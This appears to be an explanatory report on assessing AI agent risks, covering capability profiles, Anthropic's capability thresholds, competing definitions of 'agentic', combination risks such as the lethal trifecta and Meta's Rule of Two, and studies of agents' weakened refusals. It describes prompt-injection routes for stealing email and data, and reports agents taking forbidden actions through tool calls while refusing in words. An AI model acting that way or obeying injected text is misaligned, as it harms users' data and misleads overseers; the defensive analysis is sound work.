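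1. They rate how much a question demands on each scale, from 0 to 5 or more. The scales include logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and how unusual the question is. GPT-4o did most of this work from written instructions, and its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.
2. They give 15 language models 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.
3. They work out each model's ability on each scale. An ability of 4 means that the model can expect to answer half the questions at level 4.
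4. They train a simple statistical program to predict, from a question's ratings, whether a given model will answer it correctly.

One of the models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. It answered 90.5% of the questions in GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark that typically demands about level 2. It answered only 13.3% of those in the hard version of OlymMATH, which demands about level 4 or 5 on some scales. Both benchmarks are meant to test mathematical reasoning, so someone who looked at only one of the scores would get a very misleading idea of the model.

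Zhou and colleagues tested the predictions by, in effect, pairing a question that a model got right with one that it got wrong, and counting how often the program had given the first a better chance of success. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right about 84% of the time on familiar kinds of task, 81% on new tasks and 75% on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but fell to 79% on new ones.

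Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, instead gives "~88% accuracy" on new tasks. That figure seems to come from GPT-4o's result on familiar tasks, which measures how often the program put the two questions in the right order, not how many of its individual predictions were correct.

A company could use the method to send an agent's hardest cases to a person. But the method predicts whether answers will be correct, not whether they will cause harm, so a correct answer about how to spread a disease would count as a success. The study also included few extremely hard questions and didn't cover images or robots. Newer models have since far surpassed OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models in the study.

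Zhou and colleagues also found that each of the 20 benchmarks missed important parts of the ability it was supposed to measure or depended heavily on other abilities. For example, a benchmark for medical calculations mostly tested whether a model could pick out the relevant information. Safety thresholds based on test scores have the same problem, because a model's score on a test labelled "biology" may be poor evidence of whether it could help in a laboratory.

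### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

Leading developers don't need a complete map of intelligence to decide when a model requires stronger safeguards. They concentrate on a few abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, has four thresholds for the company that makes the Claude models:

| Threshold | When AI crosses it | Main safeguards that Anthropic plans |
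|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | It can significantly help someone with a basic technical background to obtain and use a weapon with catastrophic potential | Filters that block dangerous requests and answers, controls on access, attempts to break the filters, and protection against theft of the model |
| New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | It can replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would otherwise need | Protections at least as strong for a wider range of uses, and advice to governments on early detection |
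| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has some capacity for independent action and deception | Public reports on its abilities, its tendencies and how the company monitors it |
| Automated research | It can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it plausibly accounts for a doubling of the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, and systematic tests of the model's behaviour |

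Only the two weapons thresholds depend mainly on what a model knows and can do. The threshold for misaligned AI depends just as much on where people use the model. The same model could stay below it when answering questions about cooking but cross it if a company let it help train and test its own successors. Anthropic needs something close to a capability profile to apply this threshold.

The research threshold depends partly on how fast the field of AI as a whole is progressing. In Anthropic's example, a combined measure of computing power and efficiency normally grows ninefold in a year. If the pace doubled, two years' growth would happen in one, so the measure would grow 81-fold.

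In November 2026, Anthropic stated in a share prospectus that it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had published a safety document stating that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the two statements can both be true, because the safety document covers only one model, while the prospectus concerns the progress Anthropic expects to make. The policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress.

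The policy also doesn't set pass marks. Anthropic argues that AI is developing too fast to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The company instead relies on written arguments about risk, and its chief executive and a senior safety officer make the final decision. Using written arguments is more sensible than trusting one benchmark, given what Zhou and colleagues found, but it gives the company a lot of discretion over its own products. It helps that outside experts review some of the reports.

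Development doesn't automatically stop when a model crosses a capability threshold. Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the stricter ones if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Even if that is right, a reader who sees that a model has crossed a threshold still has to check which safeguards the developer put in place.

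Developers also disagree about which abilities need a threshold. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks both set thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's policy does not. Anthropic deals with cyberattacks through its usage policy and separate safeguards. Its *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* says the company is expanding these to prevent new ways of breaking widely used cryptography.

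The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers less choice about what to assess. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, applies to the most advanced models and names four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of human control over AI
- harmful manipulation of people

A developer that signs the code must define risk tiers for its models, based at least partly on their abilities, and plan safeguards for each tier. The developer chooses most of the thresholds between tiers, so two companies could assess the same four risks and still set very different ones. Signing is voluntary, but the EU AI Act's duties for these models apply whether or not a developer signs.

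### Using both on one product

An organisation can record which thresholds for catastrophic abilities a model has reached alongside a profile of the system's capabilities. Thresholds alone would leave out most everyday harm, such as a weak model paying a forged invoice, and a capability profile alone would leave out the expertise of a chat-only model.

Khoo and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent, the Researcher, that plans, converses and searches the web. A drug company might use it to review scientific papers. If the agent runs on a model that has crossed the threshold for known biological weapons, the model's developer would filter dangerous requests in every product that uses the model, however few tools the product has. The drug company would separately assess the risks, such as prompt injection through web pages, that come with the agent's three capabilities.

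The filters may block some legitimate questions about viruses. Anthropic's policy allows for trusted users who are exempt from them, so the drug company might ask for an exemption. Here is how the two records would respond to that and to two other changes:

| Change | Model's thresholds | System's capability profile | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company switches to a stronger model | May change | Stays the same | Check which thresholds the new model crosses, and test the agent again |
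| The agent gains the ability to order laboratory supplies | Stay the same | Adds business transactions | Score the new risks, and have a person approve each order |
| The developer exempts the company's scientists from the filters | Stay the same | Stays the same | Limit who can use the agent, and review its logs |

The exemption removes the main protection against misuse but changes neither record, so the company's form needs a separate entry listing which of the developer's safeguards are switched on.

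This division of work suits what each side knows. Few drug companies could test whether a model would help someone make a weapon, and the developer may not know that the agent can order supplies. But the drug company can test how well the agent does its ordinary job. Burnell and colleagues consider tests on real work essential before an organisation deploys a system. The company could give the agent fifty old research questions and have its scientists check the reports. If ten reports contained made-up facts, that would be much better evidence for the company's likelihood score than a general impression that models sometimes invent things.

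## Whether "agentic" needs a threshold

Before a company fills in any of these records, it has to decide which systems need them. GovTech Singapore wrote the ARC Framework for "agentic" systems, and some governments have guidance that applies only to such systems, so someone has to decide which systems count as agentic. For example, the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* has numbered criteria for agentic AI, on matters such as choosing a model and evaluating how agents interact.

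The alternative is to stop classifying systems as agentic or not. If a company has already recorded that a system can search the web and make payments, also calling it "agentic" may add no information.

### Competing definitions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions of an agent from computer science. The oldest and broadest comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995). They define an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through "effectors", such as a robot's arm. A thermostat meets this definition, and GovTech's *AI agents explained* uses one as its example of the simplest type of agent. The definition suits a textbook about the whole field, but regulations that adopted it would also cover thermostats.

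Yonadav Shavit and colleagues proposed a much narrower definition in a 2023 paper for OpenAI. It covers systems whose actions consistently contribute to goals over an extended period and whose behaviour nobody has specified in advance. A thermostat doesn't qualify because its manufacturer has fixed what it does. The definition leaves open how long the period must be and how much of the behaviour a developer can specify before the system stops counting as agentic.

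IMDA states that there is "no consensus" on what defines an agent, so it lists common features instead. It says agents "usually" have "some degree" of independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps towards a user's goal. The January 2026 version mentioned only planning and action, and IMDA added decision-making in the May version. Because of its qualifiers, the list describes typical agents, and a developer with an unusual system can't use it to determine firmly whether that system is an agent.

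Academic work is no more uniform. *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, published in 2026, reviews 21 peer-reviewed works and records which attributes each one gives to agentic AI:

| Attribute | Works that include it, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Complex goals | 16 |
| Autonomy | 15 |
| Adaptability | 14 |
| Interaction with the environment | 14 |
| Learning | 13 |
| Making workflows more efficient | 9 |
| Coordination with other agents | 9 |
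| Consistent behaviour over time, using memory | 1 |

The counts are rough because the reviewers sometimes inferred an attribute that a work didn't state, but no attribute appears in all 21 works. Some of the works also use "agent" in its legal sense, for someone who acts on behalf of another person. That sense depends on whose authority the system has, so a chatbot that quotes prices to a company's customers might be an agent even without tools.

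In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) argue that a system becomes agentic through its software, when developers put a model in a loop with tools so that the model can keep requesting tools and using the results until the task is finished. By their account, a leading model that only writes text has "zero agency", while a smaller, older model in a loop with write access to a database is "highly agentic".

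### Where each definition draws the line

Four systems show how much these definitions differ:

- **Plain chatbot.** It drafts text for staff and has no tools.
- **Chatbot with search.** It is the same chatbot, but it can run one web search before it answers.
- **Fixed workflow.** Ordinary software opens each supplier's invoice, asks a model to read the amount and account number, and pays. The steps never change.
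- **Coding assistant.** It plans an app, writes and runs the code, and fixes what doesn't work.

The comparison below adds two definitions because they are near the extremes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, reserves "agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several agents, according to Osmond and Jego. At the other extreme, Microsoft's *What is agentic AI?*, a training page for public sector staff, counts automated email routing and chatbots that answer questions about permits as agentic. The page defines agency as acting towards a goal "rather than simply generating responses to questions", which seems to exclude its own chatbot example.

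| Definition | Plain chatbot | Chatbot with search | Fixed workflow | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft's examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shavit and colleagues | No | Probably not | No | Yes |
| IMDA | No | Unclear | Probably not | Yes |
| Most attributes in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* | No | No | No | Yes |
| Osmond and Jego | No | Only if it can search repeatedly | No | Yes |
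| EDPS | No | No | No | Only if it coordinates several agents |

Some of these judgements are close. It is unclear whether the chatbot with search fits IMDA's description, because IMDA gives web search as an example of an action, but a single search is hardly "multiple steps".

The fixed workflow is the most troubling case because it can pay a forged invoice before anyone notices, yet five of the seven definitions exclude it or probably do. The chatbot with search comes closer to meeting some of the definitions, although it can't spend money.

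### What laws and official guidance do

Osmond and Jego compared eleven documents and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI as of March 2026. The EU AI Act, the OECD's AI principles and NIST's general risk framework all treat agents as AI systems, a category that also includes chatbots. The EU AI Act therefore imposes no additional duties for a coding assistant just because it is an agent.

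The survey has some weaknesses. One of the eleven documents is an academic paper and another is a bank's press release. The entry on Singapore relies on a general AI framework from 2020, although IMDA had published its framework for agents two months before the survey appeared.

Official documents that do describe agents differ on basic points. According to Osmond and Jego, a European Commission report and the EDPS require several agents, but guidance from New Zealand requires only one. New South Wales includes continuous learning in its definition. Osmond and Jego object that the model in a typical agent doesn't change while people use it. The apparent learning usually comes from software that saves text and adds it to the model's input later. A strict reading of the New South Wales definition would therefore exclude most of the agents it is meant to cover.

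Australia's federal guidance, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum background*, describes agentic systems as having a layer of software that coordinates one or more agents, controls their tools, and provides human oversight and safeguards. Read literally, this excludes agents without safeguards, which most need regulating. Osmond and Jego make the same mistake by including "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails" in the definition they propose for regulators. A definition should cover only what a system does, and the rules should set the safeguards.

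Singapore's definition is not legally binding, because IMDA's framework is voluntary. In August 2026 a member of parliament asked whether requirements would become mandatory for high-consequence deployments. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), replied that organisations should have controls proportionate to a system's risks and level of autonomy, and referred him to an earlier answer about high-risk AI. Neither proportionate controls nor the high-risk category depends on whether a system is an agent. The Government of Canada similarly describes a gradual progression from assistive tools to autonomous agents.

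### Reasons to draw a line

With a clear yes-or-no threshold, developers would know what the law requires before they launch a product, and courts could enforce the rule. "In proportion to its level of autonomy" is sensible advice, but a company could spend months arguing with a regulator over what it means.

A threshold also gives an organisation a simple way to apply basic safeguards. Khoo and colleagues describe the baseline part of ARC as "minimum hygiene standards" for every agentic system. Once a team knows its system counts as agentic, it has to consider those standards without first debating whether each one is worth the effort.

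The third benefit is less paperwork. ARC's printed register lists 24 risks as applicable to the plain chatbot, but 11 of them concern things it doesn't have, such as tools and memory. A company with 200 such chatbots would have to dismiss 2,200 irrelevant entries. Excluding the chatbots would leave its reviewers more time for the coding assistants.

### Reasons not to

The usual objection to a threshold is that agency comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that rules that don't distinguish between levels of autonomy will apply the same standards to very different agents, creating unnecessary barriers for some and dangerous gaps for others. Osmond and Jego reply that a loop with tools makes a system different in kind, and that people who talk about levels have misunderstood the technology.

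Osmond and Jego are right that a reviewer can look for a loop in the code, which makes the presence of a loop a much better test than "some degree" of planning. But it is a poor guide to risk, because one loop may allow two web searches while another runs for hundreds of steps with write access to a customer database. Osmond and Jego themselves call some systems "highly agentic" and say that others have "very limited real-world agency", which sounds like a scale.

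A threshold also exaggerates small changes. Suppose a company applies ARC only to systems with tools, and then adds web search to its chatbot. The number of risks to assess jumps from 0 to 26. If the company had assessed the chatbot from the start, the number would have risen from 24 to 26, and both new risks would have been about search. The larger jump gives developers an incentive to leave out a useful tool or not disclose it.

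Developers can also design around a definition:

- If the rules cover only systems with several agents, a developer can give all the tools to one agent.
- If they cover only systems that act without approval, a developer can add a button that users click without reading.
- If they cover only systems that choose their own steps, a developer can fix the order of the steps but give the model wide discretion within each one.

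Osmond and Jego make a similar point about autonomy scales. If regulators reserved the term "agentic" for levels 4 and 5, they would create a safe harbour for level 3 systems that can already plan and take several actions with tools.

Any legal boundary leads to some avoidance, so avoidance alone doesn't defeat the case for a threshold. The fixed workflow is a stronger objection, because it is an ordinary system that handles money, and most definitions of an agent exclude it even if its developer makes no effort to avoid them.

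### ARC's own position

ARC's documentation has no explicit cut-off for which systems count as agentic. GovTech Singapore's instructions for developers begin with listing a system's capabilities, and its guide for governance teams begins with adapting the taxonomy. Neither has an earlier step for deciding this.

GovTech Singapore's *What is a Baseline?* comes closest to giving a test. It explains that agents differ from standard applications of language models because they can "autonomously execute actions", mainly through tools. GovTech also contrasts systems that have "some agency" with "simpler LLM chatbots", which can do less damage. By this test, ARC would exclude a plain chatbot and include a chatbot with search.

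GovTech would probably count the fixed invoice workflow as agentic too. Its examples of agentic systems include a customer support system that passes each query through four agents in a set order, to classify it, research it, write a solution and check the quality. A system can therefore follow a fixed sequence and still count as agentic for GovTech, although Shavit and colleagues' definition would probably exclude it. The invoice workflow has only one model and no agents in the usual sense, but it makes payments by itself.

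ARC's taxonomy includes conversation, but that doesn't settle whether anyone has to fill in the form for a plain chatbot. Coding assistants and research agents also talk to their users, so conversation would belong on the list even if ARC excluded every chatbot. Still, its inclusion seems to suggest that plain chatbots count, and an earlier version of the list gave a "knowledge bot" that adjusts its tone to the user as an example.

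An organisation also cannot use ARC's "tool use" capability as the threshold. Khoo and colleagues treat their research agent as agentic, even though it lacks this capability because it has only one tool.

The documentation suggests a compromise. An earlier version of ARC had two lists of baseline controls, a short one that an organisation could enforce for all systems and a longer one for critical systems. GovTech Singapore also advises organisations to pilot the framework on two or three varied systems, including a simple one to check that it isn't too burdensome. A company could therefore include its chatbots but give them a form with only the 13 risks that apply to a system without tools. If it excludes them, it needs some other process to catch made-up facts and bad medical advice.

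### Letting capabilities trigger the duties

Some organisations decide how to treat a system by its features rather than by whether it is called "agentic". Comcast, the American telecommunications company, assigns AI systems "agency levels" based on their tools, memory, multi-step reasoning and power to change things. The first level covers a single call to a model with no tools or memory. The second allows read-only tools and includes a staff chatbot that answers questions from internal documents. At the third, a system can reason over several steps and may make low-impact changes, and people approve most of its actions.

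This is easier to apply than a general definition, because a developer can check whether a tool is read-only. But a level still combines several features into one grade. The fixed workflow's few steps and lack of memory suggest a low level, but the fact that it makes payments suggests a high one.

An organisation that keeps capability profiles can avoid this by attaching each duty to the feature that makes it necessary. For the four systems, the duties might be:

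| Feature | Duty | Systems affected |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a language model | Log inputs and outputs | All four |
| Reads text from outsiders | Check for hidden instructions | Chatbot with search, fixed workflow, coding assistant |
| Makes payments | Set a spending limit, and require approval above it | Fixed workflow |
| Changes or deletes data | Keep old versions, and require approval for destructive changes | Coding assistant |
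| Chooses its own next step | Limit the number of steps, and provide a way to stop it | Coding assistant, and the chatbot if it can search repeatedly |

If each duty is tied to a specific capability, a plain chatbot has only one duty, so its paperwork stays light without an exemption. A fixed workflow gets a spending limit whether or not anyone calls it agentic. Adding a search tool to the chatbot adds only the duty tied to search.

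This approach replaces one threshold with several smaller ones, and people will still argue about them. Reviewers may disagree, for example, over whether an automatic reminder counts as official communication. But a mistake about official communication affects only two entries in ARC's register, while a mistake about whether a system is agentic can cause the whole assessment to be skipped. The smaller thresholds are also harder to avoid. A company that wants software to pay its invoices can't give up the ability to pay them, and under GovTech Singapore's definition a binding payment counts as a business transaction whether the system uses a payment tool or clicks through the bank's website.

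An organisation therefore does not need a general threshold for its own risk assessments. Lawmakers may still need one for duties that apply to a whole system, such as registering it or paying for the harm it causes. Even then, the law could define systems by what they do. For example, it could require insurance for any software that uses AI to make payments above a certain amount without a person's approval. This rule would cover the fixed workflow without a court having to decide whether it is an agent.

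## Whether risk comes from single capabilities or from combinations

Tying each duty to one capability works only if the danger comes from that capability alone. Suppose an assistant can read incoming email, search its user's mailbox and send messages. A stranger could email it hidden instructions to find confidential messages and forward them. If the assistant lacked any one of those three abilities, the theft would fail. Such a theft is a *combination risk*, which exists only when a system has two or more particular capabilities.

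### Two ways to list a system's risks

We can write the two views as formulas for sets. Let B be the baseline risks, c₁ to cₙ the capabilities in a system's profile, and R(c) the risks that come with capability c. The symbol ∪ joins sets and counts any duplicate once. In the *additive model*, the system's risks are:

B ∪ R(c₁) ∪ R(c₂) ∪ … ∪ R(cₙ)

In the *combination model*, pairs and larger groups of capabilities bring further risks. Let T₁ to Tₘ be all the groups of two or more capabilities in the profile, and R(T) the risks that need every capability in group T. The system's risks are then:

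B ∪ R(c₁) ∪ … ∪ R(cₙ) ∪ R(T₁) ∪ R(T₂) ∪ … ∪ R(Tₘ)

The ARC register follows the additive model. Khoo and colleagues trace each risk to a single source, so a developer can add up the numbers, as in the Researcher's total of 28. They mention risks from the interaction of capabilities only as an example of residual risk. Developers therefore consider these risks last, after choosing their controls, and have no list of them to check.

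ARC can arguably account for combinations through the impact score, but nothing on the form prompts assessors to consider them. For example, according to the register, prompt injection through a website can lead to any kind of hazard, so an assessor should give it a higher impact score for an agent that can also open confidential files and send messages.

Whether a risk counts as a combination also depends on how finely the taxonomy divides capabilities. An agent with computer use can open a malicious web page, look through private files and send an email with the same mouse and keyboard. ARC counts computer use as one capability, but a finer taxonomy might count these actions as three.

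### Which combinations an organisation could list

ARC's 12 capabilities form 66 pairs, 220 triples and 4,083 groups of two or more. If a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each, the pairs would take about 17 hours and the triples 55. All 4,083 groups would take more than 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. A central team could therefore review every pair, and perhaps every triple, but not every group.

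The number of possible combinations also grows quickly. Khoo and colleagues' paper lists 13 capabilities, because it counts conversation separately from work with images, audio and video. That one extra entry adds 12 pairs and 66 triples.

Most pairs would need no entry. The team could keep only those for which someone can describe a harm that neither capability would cause alone. Here are three plausible examples:

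| Pair | Harm that needs both | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet and search access, official communication | The agent finds a false claim online and publishes it in the company's name | Have a person approve messages that rely on web sources |
| Agent delegation, business transactions | Two agents each pay the same invoice | Check every payment against a shared record |
| Code execution, system management | A faulty script changes access rights on hundreds of machines | Run scripts without administrator rights |

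Each developer would then check only the pairs in their own system. The Researcher's three capabilities form three pairs and one triple, and the Vibe Coder's seven form 21 pairs and 35 triples.

### Are systems with more capabilities riskier?

Khoo and colleagues' claim that systems with more capabilities are "inherently riskier" holds in one case, when one system can do everything another can and more. Whether risks come from single capabilities or from combinations, the more capable system then has all of the other's risks and usually some new ones.

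The claim can fail when the profiles differ, as with the research assistant and the payment agent compared earlier. The printed register lists 13 capability-specific risks for the research assistant but only 2 for an access agent, whose single capability, system management, lets it change staff's access rights. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the assistant's risks has a one-in-ten chance of costing $2,000 in a year, and each of the access agent's has a one-in-a-hundred chance of costing $1 million. The expected annual loss is then $2,600 for the assistant and $20,000, almost eight times as much, for the access agent, even though it has far fewer risks.

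Adding a capability can make an existing risk less likely. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, gave a small Llama model questions about material on Wikipedia. Its average accuracy score was 2.15 out of 5 without a search tool and 2.95 with one. Search can therefore reduce mistakes while exposing the model to malicious pages. Neither formula captures that trade-off, because both list risks without measuring them.

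### The lethal trifecta

The best-known combination rule comes from Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Willison is the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". He warns against giving one agent all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

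The danger arises because a language model receives its user's instructions and the content it is working on as one stream of text, so it can't reliably tell which instructions to obey. An attacker who can add text to that stream may therefore be able to direct the model, and the other two abilities give the attacker access to data worth stealing and a way to send it out.

Willison points out that external communication can be as simple as loading an image, because the request to the website can carry stolen information. A link that the user clicks can do the same. When researchers have reported such weaknesses in commercial products, the suppliers have usually blocked the route by which the information could leave.

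That remedy is less available to people who assemble their own agents. A user who adds tools through the Model Context Protocol can complete the trifecta without noticing. Sometimes a single tool supplies all three capabilities. Willison describes a GitHub connection that could read public bug reports, open private code and publish changes where an outsider could see them.

He is also sceptical of products that filter out malicious instructions. An attacker can get past a filter that catches 95% of attacks by trying repeatedly. If each of 20 differently worded emails has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. Removing one of the three abilities gives much stronger protection because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

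### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Starting a new session removes the earlier text from the model's context.

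The Rule of Two differs from the trifecta mainly in that its property C includes making changes as well as communicating. Unlike the trifecta, it therefore covers attacks that do serious harm without stealing anything, such as making an agent delete a database.

Meta also allows an agent to switch between configurations. For example, it might browse the web without access to internal systems, then lose its ability to communicate before it gains that access. The switch has to be one-way because any malicious text from the web is still in the session.

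### An email assistant with one ability removed

Meta uses an email assistant as its main example. The version below can also delete messages, which shows where the two rules differ:

| Version of the assistant | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Reads all incoming mail, searches the mailbox, sends and deletes | All three present | Needs supervision |
| Reads mail only from trusted senders | Avoided | Satisfied |
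| Reads new mail but can't search stored messages | Weakened, as new mail can be private too | Satisfied only if the new mail and the account aren't sensitive |
| Can't communicate externally, but can still delete | Avoided | Needs supervision |
| Needs approval to send or delete | Avoided if no other route out exists | Satisfied |

Restricting the assistant to trusted senders keeps most malicious text away from the model. But a salesperson needs to hear from new customers, and an attacker might take over a trusted colleague's account.

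Removing an email assistant's access to stored messages only partly protects private data, because new mail can also contain it, as when a password-reset link arrives. The tool that exposes the assistant to strangers therefore also gives it private data. Meta's version without private data avoids this problem by running in a test environment, but that doesn't help someone with a real inbox.

Requiring approval is probably the best choice for most people, because the assistant can still read everything and prepare replies. The company also has to block other ways for data to get out, such as images that load from outside websites. Meta itself cautions that people may confirm a warning blindly.

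### Reading and writing in trusted and untrusted places

CAISI's second taxonomy of tools, which NIST published alongside the functional one, sorts agents by whether their tools can only read or can also write (change something), and by whether they work in a trusted environment:

| | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusted environment** | Looking up documents to answer a question | Using one application through its screen or programming interface | Coding in a trusted repository |
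| **Untrusted environment** | Deep research on the web | Using a browser | Using a whole computer |

This grid is more practical than a list of all 66 pairs. A company could apply light controls to the top left and strict ones to the bottom right. The email assistant belongs in the bottom row because anyone can write to it, and its column depends on the limits on what it can send and delete.

CAISI's table does not record whether an agent has access to private data. A research agent that reads only public websites and one that also reads the company's contracts could both be classified as deep research. The second agent may have all three parts of the trifecta, since even a "read only" web request can send information out. Meta addresses this in its hypothetical travel assistant by refusing web addresses that the agent has constructed itself. Adding access to private data as a third property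 would give the table 12 cells instead of six, which is still few enough to use.

### Do added tools change how a model behaves?

The trifecta argument holds however the model behaves, because an attacker can't use an agent to steal data if the agent can't send anything out. Adding a tool might also make the model itself less careful, which could raise the likelihood of risks already on the system's list. Khoo and colleagues cite three studies from 2025 as evidence that agents are more prone to unsafe behaviour than the models inside them.

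Yu and colleagues' study is one of the three. Khoo and colleagues cite it under its earlier title, *Safety Devolution in AI Agents*. Yu and colleagues tested four small open models and GPT-4o-mini with no search tool, with Wikipedia search and with open web search. Another model scored the answers to four sets of biased or harmful requests.

Every model refused less often when it had search. On one set of harmful prompts, a small Qwen model refused 96% without search, 68% with Wikipedia and 55% with one of the web agents. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell less, from 96% to 85% with Wikipedia and 89% with that web agent. Adding search affected refusals much more consistently than switching from Wikipedia to the web. In a separate test, retrieving a single document caused most of the decline, and retrieving more added little.

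Yu and colleagues also tested agents with more tools:

| System | Refused biased requests | Refused harmful requests | Bias score (out of 5) | Safety score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 92% | 97% | 4.37 | 4.95 |
| Agent with web search | 76% | 88% | 3.44 | 4.72 |
| Agent with search, code, files, email and planning | 66% | 85% | 3.74 | 4.91 |
| OpenAI's Operator | 42% | 79% | 2.71 | 4.56 |

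The agent with many tools refused slightly less often than the one with only search, but its answers scored higher on both bias and safety, where higher scores are better. This result doesn't fit well with the view that each added capability makes a system less safe. Operator did worst, but it is a different product, so its tools may not be the reason.

The models were mostly small, and the tests used short exchanges in English. On a set of harmful web tasks, adding Wikipedia search cut refusals from 82% to 24% in the smallest Gemma model. The drop was smaller but still substantial in the largest, from 91% to 70%. The numbers would probably differ for current leading models.

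### From chatbot to browser agent

In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) compared models as chatbots and as agents that operate a web browser. They wrote 100 harmful tasks, each with a chat version and a browser version. GPT-4o attempted 12% of them as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. The other browser agents ranged from 10% for Llama 3.1 to 67% for GPT-4 Turbo, so the choice of model mattered as much as the browser did.

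Kumar and colleagues also tried to find out why the models were less cautious as agents than as chatbots. Giving the models dummy tools, such as one for sending email, left them about as cautious as the chatbots. Adding a very long web page to the prompt also made little difference, except with Gemini. The researchers suggest that safety training hadn't prepared the models for agentic settings, which combine long inputs with tool use.

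There is reason for some caution about these results, because most of the tasks used imitation websites and most of the behaviour was judged by GPT-4o, which made some errors in both directions. The researchers also counted attempts rather than successful harm, and all the models date from 2024.

*Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang et al., 2025), Khoo and colleagues' third source, identifies three causes of this vulnerability in how developers build web agents: putting the user's request in the system prompt, generating actions in several steps, and feeding the model a running record of what it has seen and done. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), the paper's agent failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, while the model alone refused all of them. In ARC's terms, these causes look more like components and design than capabilities, so two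 agents with the same capability profile could differ greatly in how often they refuse. Coding agents seem to have a similar problem. The survey cites a study in which attacks on a model succeeded about 1.6 times as often, on average, when it was placed inside a coding agent.

### Newer experiments

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated the steps between chatting and acting. They gave eight open models the same harmful requests under several conditions, and measured how many the models refused. Four of the models show the range:

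| Model | Ordinary chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, but told to answer in words | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 97% | 72% | 61% |
| Qwen3 32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 78% |

Describing the model as an agent changed little. Making the tools visible reduced refusals in all eight models, even though the researchers had told them to answer in words. In the version shown here, that step accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop in refusals.

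Rodríguez and colleagues found that the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. But when tools were involved, a request had to register as more harmful before the model refused it.

Rodríguez and colleagues' result conflicts with Kumar and colleagues' finding that tools alone made little difference. The choice of models may explain some of the conflict, since Kumar and colleagues tested mostly large commercial ones, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost far more of its caution than the 70-billion one. But the larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one, so size isn't the whole explanation. The comparison between chat and action is also imperfect, because Rodríguez and colleagues used a language model to judge the chat answers and software to detect the tool calls.

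In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, and defined 20 forbidden actions that software could detect. They focused on requests that a model had refused in chat. When given tools, the five models took a forbidden action in 10% to 52% of those cases.

Command R had the lowest figure but wasn't necessarily the most careful model, because it used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those uses was unsafe. A company that encouraged it to use its tools more might get a much worse result. Safety reminders in the prompt helped some models a lot. They cut Gemma's figure from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%. Gupta and colleagues tested agents without memory or planning. Their tool prompts also named specific tools that the chat prompts didn't, so the wording may account for some of the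 gap.

An earlier study with a similar design, *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), tested six models and found cases where a model refused in words while its tool call carried out the forbidden action. Even with safety reminders, 219 such cases remained. Rules enforced while the agents ran reduced information leaks in all six models but didn't noticeably discourage attempts at forbidden actions. A company therefore has to check the record of an agent's tool calls rather than rely on its written refusal.

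### What the experiments leave open

None of these studies cleanly tests whether two capabilities are worse together than the sum of their separate effects. That would take four versions of a system: one with neither capability, one with each, and one with both. If U is the rate of unsafe behaviour, the extra effect of the combination is:

U(both) − U(first only) − U(second only) + U(neither)

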